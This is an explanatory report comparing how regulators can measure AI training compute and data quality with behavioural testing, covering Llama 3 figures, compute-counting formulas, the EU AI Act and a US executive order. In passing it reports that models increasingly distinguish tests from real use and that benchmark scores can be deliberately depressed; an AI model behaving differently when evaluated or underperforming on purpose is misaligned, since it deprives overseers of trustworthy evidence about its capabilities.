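# Measuring AI compute and training-data quality for regulation, and how this differs from testing model behaviour

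## What are compute and training data, and what does it mean to evaluate them?

The two main inputs to a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a very large body of text and a very large amount of calculation, known as "compute". A regulator can try to judge how capable or risky such a model is by evaluating its behaviour or its inputs. Behavioural evaluation means giving the trained model tasks or prompts and scoring what it does. Input evaluation means measuring the compute used to train the model and the data it learned from.

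### From raw text to a working model

Most leading developers publish little about how they build their models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama Team, gives a good deal of detail. Its largest model, Llama 3 405B, is therefore a convenient example, although leading models have since advanced well beyond it.

Preparing training data starts with collecting text, much of it from the web, and discarding a lot of it. Meta dropped sites with large amounts of personal information or adult content. It then removed repeated web addresses, near-identical documents, and lines that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. It used simple rules to remove other junk, such as error messages, and small models to score the remaining pages for quality. In the final mix, about half the text was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code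 and 8% was multilingual.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, small units that are often parts of words. Llama 3's English tokens average 3.94 characters. The model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 61 trillion characters at that average, roughly the length of 60 million long novels.

The model is a collection of adjustable numbers called parameters (405 billion of them in this case). During pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token in a text, software compares the prediction with the actual token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the error slightly smaller. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which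 encodes a great deal of information about language and the world but does not yet follow instructions the way an assistant should.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of several answers is better. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that a program has checked. Some of the data at this stage is synthetic, meaning generated by a model or other software. Post-training used to take far less compute than pre-training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. That estimate is now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to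 extra compute at the time of use.

Running the trained model is called inference. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its answer token by token. A single request needs far fewer operations than a training run, but a popular model answers so many requests that the total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, use more inference compute on each question and so do better on hard problems. Inference compute therefore also affects what a system can do, even though it isn't counted in training compute.

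### Operations, and operations per second

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the number of training tokens.

A similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, stands for floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip, which runs at 312 trillion FLOP/s and so performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

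That calculation assumes that the chip runs at its rated speed all week, which never quite happens in training, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the rated speed that a training run achieves is its utilisation. The rated speed itself depends on the number format. NVIDIA lists its H100 chip at 34 trillion FLOP/s for very precise 64-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for coarse 8-bit ones. For BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, it lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure counts a shortcut that skips certain zeros. Without the shortcut, the peak is 989 trillion. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports a measured speed of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100, a utilisation of 56%. Meta, which had to coordinate 16,384 H100s at once, got about 400 trillion from each, or 41%. An outsider who knew how many chips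 Meta used and for how long, but assumed they ran at the ordinary peak speed, would overstate the total compute by a factor of about 2.4.

Laws and official guidance often refer to three amounts of compute: 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. For scale, the 16,384 chips in Meta's cluster, at 400 trillion operations per second each, perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations every second. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists the estimated compute of small models at the low end of the range.

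| Training compute | One H100 at Meta's speed | 16,384 H100s at Meta's speed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 7.9 years | 4.2 hours | Llama 3.2 3B (3 billion parameters, 9 trillion tokens) took about 1.6 times as much |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 years | 17.7 days | About a quarter of Llama 3 405B |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 years | 177 days | About 2.6 times Llama 3 405B |

Llama 3 405B itself took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pre-training, or 67 days at this pace if nothing broke. (Things did break: faulty chips alone interrupted the run 148 times.)

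Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10²⁵ operations would cost $7 million and one of 10²⁶ would cost $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per H100 per hour, which they considered optimistic. Those totals also imply that the chips run at roughly 70% of peak speed. At the speed Meta achieved, the runs would cost about $12.5 million and $125 million at the same hourly price, excluding staff and experiments. Runs of this size soon stop being exceptional, since the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote.

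### Why data quality has no unit of its own

Compute is a single quantity, so people can rank any two training runs by it once they agree on which operations to count. There is no agreed standard for that yet.

The quantity of data also has a unit, the token, but the length of a token depends on the tokeniser (the software that cuts up text). When Meta replaced the tokeniser between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the average English token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same English text now counts as about a fifth fewer tokens.

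Data quality is harder to measure. It is how well a dataset meets stated requirements for a given purpose, which usually include accuracy, completeness and representativeness. These requirements can conflict. If a developer deletes every web page that contains mistakes, the dataset becomes more accurate but may lose most of its text in some small language. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to trade for coverage, because the data doesn't determine this.

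Developers mostly avoid this problem by judging data on how it affects a model. Meta's staff looked at the repeated lines their filter deleted and found good text among the menus and cookie warnings, but they kept the filter because models performed better with it. To value a small specialised dataset, they took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters, finished its training on a mix containing 30% of the new data, and checked how well it performed.

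The number this gives depends on the model as much as on the data. When Meta added practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to the last phase of training, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 24.0% on one and 6.4% on the other. The gain was negligible for the 405-billion-parameter model, even though the data was just as accurate.

A benchmark score also reflects the developer's purpose, which may differ from the regulator's. A health regulator might ask whether the records in a dataset resemble the patients a diagnostic tool will serve. A security agency might ask whether a web collection contains instructions for growing a pathogen. The same dataset could do well on Meta's test and badly on both of these. So a quality score means little until someone states the requirements behind it, whereas a compute figure such as 10²⁵ FLOP at least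 refers to the same kind of quantity for everyone.

### What a regulator can do with a measurement

A regulator can use a measurement as a trigger, so that legal duties begin once a model passes a certain value. It can require disclosure of the measurement, to the public or only to an authority. It can set a minimum standard that a product must meet before it goes on sale. Or it can have someone other than the developer audit the measurement by checking it against records, hardware or the data itself.

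Regulators today use compute as a trigger for legal duties and require developers to disclose it confidentially. The clearest case is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose AI explains that training compute above 10²³ FLOP is one sign that a model is "general-purpose", meaning it can competently do a wide range of tasks. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and adds further duties. Developers must also document their computational resources and show the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request. A minimum standard would make little sense, since nobody wants to require developers to use more compute. Audits are not yet regular practice. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification,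 and Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, still treated verifying training runs as a challenge to solve.

Regulation of training data currently relies on public disclosure. The EU has also enacted a minimum standard for data, but it does not apply yet. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these summaries, they must cover the types and sources of data, including the top 10% of all web domains from which the provider scraped text (smaller firms may list fewer). But in late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

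Under the minimum standard, developers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to meet data-quality requirements. After a legislative delay, these will apply from 2 December 2027 to most such systems and from 2 August 2028 to those inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* notes that the Commission does not plan to audit the training content behind the public summaries, although it can act on complaints. Data has no numerical trigger either, and a dataset's quality or size is only one of several criteria the Commission weighs when deciding whether to single out an individual model.

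This division of labour makes some sense. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light and reversible duties, such as notifying the authorities and running tests, and that heavier obligations should wait for better evidence about the model. Compute suits that role because it is easy to measure early, though it is a poor guide to any specific danger. Data quality depends on purpose, so it fits more naturally in rules for systems with a known purpose, such as hiring tools and medical devices, than in rules for general chatbots.

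### From inputs to risk

Measuring compute and training data for regulation assumes that these inputs shape what a model can do, and that the risk depends on both its capabilities and how people use it.

As compute grows, a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, tends to fall along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss usually goes with better performance on real tasks, although that relationship is less regular. Training data influences which tasks a model does well. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models still do worse in languages that are rare in their training text. As training methods improve, the same capability takes fewer operations, so the link between compute and capability weakens over time.

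How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on many factors that can't be measured from the model itself. Heim and Koessler list how many people want to misuse AI and how capable they are, whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. The number of users also matters because a flaw in a widely used model affects more people.

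People disagree about how reliable the whole chain is. The preamble to the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because each correlation in the chain is imperfect and the imperfections add up. Behavioural evaluation starts at capability, midway along the chain, so it avoids the uncertainty in the first step. However, it doesn't show how people will use the model, and it depends on the tests bringing out what the model can really do.

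## What do measurements of inputs show that tests of behaviour do not?

A regulator can measure a model's inputs before the model exists. Behavioural tests require a trained version, and by then the developer may already have a model on its servers that is dangerous or worth stealing. Inputs can also help explain why a model fails, whereas a test shows only that it fails. But measuring inputs can't establish for certain what the finished product can do, and most disagreement about input evaluation is over how much this limitation matters.

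### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator first needs a cheap way to find the few models worth a closer look, and that compute does this better than anything else available. They don't claim that compute is the best measure of risk, and they accept that capability tests come closer to what regulators care about.

One advantage of measuring compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. The developer has to settle the size of the model and the amount of data before it books the chips, and with millions of dollars at stake it has good reason to get the estimate right. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training run, such as strong protection against theft of the model, which would come too late if they depended on a test of the finished model.

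Compute is also easy to calculate, and the figure doesn't go out of date the way a benchmark does. Cloud companies that rent out chips could confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. And because ten times the compute costs roughly ten times the money, a compute threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply. This last advantage fades as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, and at that rate a training run of a given size costs a tenth as much after seven years.

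Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are harder to evade than benchmarks. A developer that cuts its compute to stay below a threshold ends up with a weaker model, which is more or less what the regulator wanted, whereas a developer can deliberately score low on a benchmark and keep the capability. Better algorithms are an exception because they deliver the same capability for less compute, but Heim and Koessler class them as natural progress rather than evasion. The threshold still misses the more efficient model, whatever its developer intended, so someone has to keep updating it. The argument also assumes that compute tracks capability reasonably well, which the researcher Sara Hooker disputes.

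Regulators in other fields already screen this way. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. That number is easy to check and helps the regulator find roughly the right companies, even though a platform does not suddenly become dangerous when it reaches that size.

### What the data can explain

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, point out that capability can depend greatly on the quality of the training data, which compute doesn't measure. Compute is least informative about specialised models. Heim and Koessler note that biological tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more to what they can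 do.

The stronger reason to examine data is that doing so can expose faults a test might never trigger. Suppose a company builds a tool that spots skin cancer, using photographs from a few clinics where nearly all the patients have light skin. The tool will score well on other photographs from the same clinics, because those also include few patients with darker skin. A count of patients by skin type would reveal the problem quickly. A tester could also find it with a more varied set of photographs, but would first have to suspect that something was missing.

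Illegal content is a fault in the dataset itself. A developer that copied private medical records into its training data may have broken the law even if the model never repeats them, and a tester would need luck to find a prompt that makes the model do so. Heim and Koessler observe that privacy and copyright problems arise at any amount of compute, so they want the rules on both to cover every general-purpose model.

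Training data can also help show whether a test score reflects a model's ability. If a benchmark's questions were in the training text, the model may have memorised the answers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes this contamination as a common limitation of automated benchmarks. Meta's experiment with practice problems raises a milder version of the same concern. The problems improved its small model's mathematics scores, but the scores alone couldn't show whether the model had become better at mathematics or only at those two tests. An auditor with the dataset can search it for the benchmark's questions and discount the score accordingly.

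Measurements of inputs do not show what a model has learned. A model may learn very little from a document that appeared once in its training data, and it may work out things that no document contained. *Deep Ignorance* found that models trained without certain dangerous biology texts could still use that information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. So a dataset without such texts is some evidence that the model itself lacks the knowledge, but weak evidence about what the model can do in a product that can look things up.

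### What only behaviour can show

Post-training is the biggest problem for anyone who relies on compute alone. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could perform like one trained with up to 2 × 10²⁶, although fine-tuning took very little extra compute when they wrote. They would exclude post-training from the compute count, partly because developers repeat it so often, and have testers examine the enhanced model instead.

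Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote in 2025 that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, citing reasoning models and synthetic training data. They still recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which only requires a rough ranking.

A model's training compute is the same whether it is used to draft emails, rank job applicants or run commands on a company's servers. Heim and Koessler want separate rules for applications such as hiring, where discrimination depends on how an employer uses the model. Testing before release also has limits, because people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, as Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges.

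Some behavioural tests are much harder to run than others. Hobbhahn and colleagues call benchmarks simple and note that developers typically run them anyway. Heim and Koessler call capability evaluation very challenging and say that doing it comprehensively takes significant effort. Both descriptions seem right, because running a standard set of questions takes little effort, but it is harder to establish that a model can't help someone do something dangerous. If a tester tries to get such help and fails, that may only mean that the tester went about it badly.

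### How tests of behaviour mislead

Test results depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the answer a good deal, and so can extra attempts. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a tester has about a 10% chance of seeing a success in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300.

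If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts is pᵏ. At p = 0.97, a model given four attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the chance that it succeeds all four times is only 89%. A security agency should worry about the chance of at least one success, since an attacker can keep trying, while a hospital should care about the chance that all attempts succeed, since it needs the model to be right every time.

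*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between models' best and consistent performance on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam includes only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and reached 100% on a measure that gives credit for one success in several attempts. When the models had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and related prompts, those five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the difference between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

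These figures don't give the error rate in everyday use, because the questions were ones that models were already known to fail. They also go out of date quickly, as Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months. Still, the figures show that a single-try score of 97% is compatible with quite different levels of reliability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

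Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Leading models now routinely score above 90% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models*, so it no longer distinguishes between them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that as models improve, only the hardest questions remain informative, that writing these requires scarce experts, and that private companies have too little incentive to keep paying for replacements.

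According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Measurements of training compute avoid this problem because a model can't change the number of operations that went into training it, although its developer can misreport that number.

| | Training compute | Training data | Behaviour |
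|---|---|---|---|
| When the evidence exists | As an estimate before training, as a total afterwards | Once the developer has assembled the dataset | Once there is a trained version, and again after every change |
| What it measures | Operations performed | Content, sources and gaps | Performance on chosen tasks under chosen conditions |
| How it errs | Misses efficient or heavily post-trained models, and catches some harmless large ones | Leaves open what the model learned | Misses abilities the tester failed to bring out, and overrates a model that has seen the questions |
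| Access it needs | Model size and token count, or records of chip use | The dataset or good samples of it, which may be secret or personal | The running model, and for thorough tests the ability to fine-tune it |
| Decision it supports | Which developers must notify, and which models need testing | Whether to remove, add or correct data | Which safeguards to require, and whether to release |

### One model from plan to release

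Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron, with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. (Heron and all its results are invented.)

In January, the developer has only a plan for Heron. The plan implies about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or 42 days on a cluster like the one Meta used for Llama 3. From this figure, a European regulator can already tell that Heron will exceed the threshold for extra duties. The developer can also list the data sources it intends to use. It can predict Heron's behaviour only by extrapolating from smaller models, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

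By March the dataset is ready, but there is still no model to test. An auditor searches the dataset and finds several hundred questions from a standard medical exam, with the answers, and almost no medical text in Hungarian. These findings don't change the compute estimate.

Pre-training ends in May, and the chip records show that total compute was close to the plan. Heron scores 86% on the medical exam. Because of the auditor's findings in March, the testers drop the leaked questions, and the score falls to 74%. Heron also completes 6 of 100 hacking tasks.

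In July the developer finishes post-training, which adds 5% to the compute, and connects Heron to tools for running code and checking its own work. It now completes 41 of the 100 hacking tasks. Anyone tracking only the compute total would see little change since May.

Heron goes on sale in September, and a clinic in Budapest soon finds that it gives bad advice about doses. The March audit suggests that the training data had too little Hungarian medical text, and that adding more may help. But the audit could not have shown in advance that the errors would be about doses, or how often they would occur.

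### Two ways to select a model

Under European Union rules, once a model's training compute passes the threshold, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers should notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. For Heron, that would be around January, before the behavioural evidence is available.

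The United States starts by testing models' behaviour. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute threshold.

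Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Nothing in this section of the order may be read as authorising mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

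The American test measures cyber risk more directly. It would detect the jump in Heron's hacking ability between May and July, which the compute total barely reflects. It could also identify a version of Heron trained more efficiently, with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would fall below the EU's threshold. The Commission could still single that model out under the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*, but it would first have to notice it. But the American test can't start until there is something to test, it wouldn't select a model whose only dangerous skill was in biology, and it depends on the developer coming forward.

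This may not be fully voluntary in practice. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an informal process in which developers probably judged that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying. In the two months after the order, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks.

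Outsiders can see little of the results. The administration finalised its framework by early August, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gave no details of its contents. The framework was still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted its Astra model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the NSA's deputy director declined to name participants.

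If nobody outside the government has seen a test's questions, they can't easily end up in training data, and developers can't tune their models to them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for protected questions for much the same reason, but it also asks for transparent procedures and institutional independence. De Mooy's proposal would partly combine these aims. The government would keep its detailed tests classified and publish a simple screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know when to expect a review. Export controls have long combined public limits, such as those on the length of encryption keys, with secret methods of assessment.

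A later White House agreement has a broader scope but is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Behavioural criteria for the EU

The EU AI Act uses compute as an indicator of a model's capabilities. Under *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials are to judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. A model that passes the compute threshold is only presumed to have them. The Act leaves open how to measure these capabilities directly. In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published several outside studies that propose ways to do it. The studies are advisory and do not represent Commission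 policy.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a set of benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Their worked example uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models. They apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures how the models differ. This works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In earlier research that they cite, three such sums accounted for 97% of the variation. Under their proposal, a new model has high-impact capabilities if its weighted score reaches that of a reference model. To save effort, a model that does badly on an individual benchmark is ruled out without being tested on the rest.

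The reference model in the example is GPT-4o, from 2024, which any leading model would now beat easily. The method works with any reference model, so choosing one is a policy decision. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the reference has to be updated as models improve, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the whole procedure every six months. They also suggest private benchmarks to prevent contamination, and safeguards against developers who score low on purpose, though developers also have a reason not to do this because their customers want to see high scores. A larger weakness is that a general score is a poor measure of particular dangers. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks are no use for assessing biological capabilities.

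*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* applies similar thinking to deciding whether a model is general-purpose in the first place. Current guidance relies on compute as a sign of generality. The framework would instead score models in four broad areas of cognitive ability and combine the scores into a single measure.

Modified models are harder to regulate because someone must decide when a company that fine-tunes another company's model has made a new one, with its own legal duties. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, suggest comparing the behaviour of the two versions directly. Testers could compare their abilities across a range of skills, or compare their answers question by question, which would reveal changes that don't affect the average score. An easier option is to use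 inputs as a proxy, such as how much compute and data went into the modification.

That proxy is only as good as the evidence linking it to changes in behaviour, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call for experiments to establish the link. They know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will arrive soon. They set no numerical threshold for either method because they consider how much change makes a model new to be a question for law and policy.

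## How is training compute counted?

A developer can count the operations in a training run from the hardware or from the model. The hardware method uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. The parameter method needs only the size of the model and the number of tokens it processed. For well-documented runs, the two usually give similar totals. There is less agreement about which operations to include, and that choice can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

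### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Meta has published enough to do this for Llama 3.1 405B, the large Llama 3 model in the earlier examples. Developers often multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran to get chip-hours. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page that reproduces Meta's documentation, lists 30.84 million H100 hours for the 405B model.

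1. 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds gives 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds.
2. At the H100's ordinary BF16 peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.
3. They achieved about 41% of the peak, so the estimate is 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Utilisation is the hardest of the four numbers for an outsider to find. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Someone who knew Meta's chip-hours but had to guess the utilisation could estimate anywhere from 2.2 × 10²⁵ to 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

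Developers often calculate utilisation from the model's design. In NVIDIA's instructions for testing chips on Llama 3.1 405B, the user multiplies the number of text sequences in a training step by the operations each sequence requires, which are derived from the model's architecture. The user then divides the result by the number of operations the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time. A developer that measures utilisation this way has already used a version of the parameter method, so agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence that the count is right.

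The hardware method works for any training technique, provided the developer controls the chips, but it can't separate two jobs that share a chip. If a rule excludes some kinds of computation, the developer has to run that computation on separate hardware or use the parameter method instead.

### Counting from the model

The parameter method uses a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from the two passes training makes through the model for every token.

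In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. The chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. With two operations per parameter, a model with N parameters uses 2N operations per token.

The backward pass makes two calculations for each parameter to work out how to reduce the error. The first is how the error depends on the parameter, which determines the parameter's adjustment. The second is how the error depends on the parameter's input, which is used to adjust the parameters in the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4N operations per token and the two passes together take 6N. Adjusting the parameters adds very little because it happens once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

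For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the figure Meta published.

The same reasoning covers training that changes only part of a model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta gave Llama 3 experimental image and video abilities by training extra components while keeping the language parameters frozen. A frozen parameter isn't adjusted, so it takes four operations per token instead of six. A developer that freezes 90% of a model and trains the rest can still use 4.2N operations per token, or 70% of what training the whole model takes.

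Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, takes more compute per token. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training then favours the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to write the answers, another to run them through a fixed reference copy of the model, and a full training pass to update the parameters. The total is 2N + 2N + 6N, or 10N for every token the model writes, so counting only the update would leave out 40% of the compute.

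### Long inputs

Erben and colleagues cite a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 7% above the simple formula's result. Most of the difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. The number of comparisons depends on the length of the input, so a formula that uses only the number of parameters and tokens leaves them out.

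The size of the gap is easy to check. The formulas in *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models, imply that each comparison takes four operations per layer for every unit of the model's width (the number of values that represent one token). Training triples this to twelve. Since a token looks only backwards, it is compared on average with about half the input, which brings the figure down to six:

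extra operations per token ≈ 6 × layers × width × input length

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). Attention adds 4% to the basic 6N with inputs of 8,192 tokens, which Meta used for most of the training, and 67% with inputs of 131,072 tokens. About 5% of the training used such long inputs, so attention adds a weighted average of 7.3%. This brings the total to 4.07 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the detailed figure.

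Even detailed counts use different conventions. NVIDIA gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than the simple formula gives, rather than 4% more. NVIDIA's figure is probably higher because it includes every pair of tokens, even the half that the model does not use.

For a model of this type, the extra share from attention is roughly the input length divided by twelve times the width. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a similar test for when developers can safely use 6ND, but a footnote compares the input length with the number of parameters instead of the width, which looks like a mistake. Llama 3.1 405B would pass that test even with inputs of a hundred billion tokens, where attention would account for nearly all the compute. The mistake does no harm while most training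 uses short inputs, but a developer that trained mainly on very long ones could follow the footnote and report far too little compute.

### How far apart the methods can be

For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware estimate is nearly a fifth higher than the parameter estimate. Attention explains part of the gap. The chip-hours probably also include work beyond pre-training, since they amount to 78 days on 16,384 chips, and pre-training needed about 67 days at the speed Meta achieved.

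Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier research that found a maximum difference of a factor of two, although a standard deviation of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of two.

One of the European Commission's examples seems to show a much larger gap between the methods. The Commission lists an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, based on 370,000 H100 hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. To reach that total under 6ND, the model would have had to process about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as any model listed in *UberWeb*. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, for which *UberWeb* lists 9 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10²² FLOP. If it is the same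 model, the two estimates differ by a factor of twelve and fall on opposite sides of the 10²³ line that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The assumed utilisation may be too high. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may also contribute, because running the larger model takes chip time that the small model's parameter count doesn't reflect.

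There is no consensus on which method to prefer. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, describes the parameter method as more precise and often preferable. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and discloses less about a model's design. But they would have developers report both estimates and average them, partly because a large gap could reveal an error or an undercount. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex the harmonic mean, but the difference is small. When the estimates differ by a factor of two, the geometric mean is only 6% higher.

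The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold for systemic risk, and still be within the allowed error. The Commission also asks for the figure to two significant digits, which is more precision than a 30% margin of error justifies.

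### Number formats and sparse models

The hardware method requires knowing which number format the developer used, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. On NVIDIA's figures for the H100, confusing 16-bit with 8-bit numbers would double or halve the estimate. If one chip handles several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which may overstate the total but won't understate it.

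The parameter method avoids this problem because its formula is the same for every number format. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. The justification is that extra precision makes a model only marginally better for the same number of operations.

Erben and colleagues depart from this principle for models that use 1-bit numbers. Such models replace most multiplications with additions, which take far less energy. The researchers suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, a number they get by comparing the energy that the two kinds of operation consume (7.66 picojoules against 0.20). An energy ratio doesn't measure the number of operations, so counting the additions would be more consistent. With the suggested adjustment, a training run that would ordinarily count as 10²⁶ FLOP would count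 as 2.6 × 10²⁴ and drop below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

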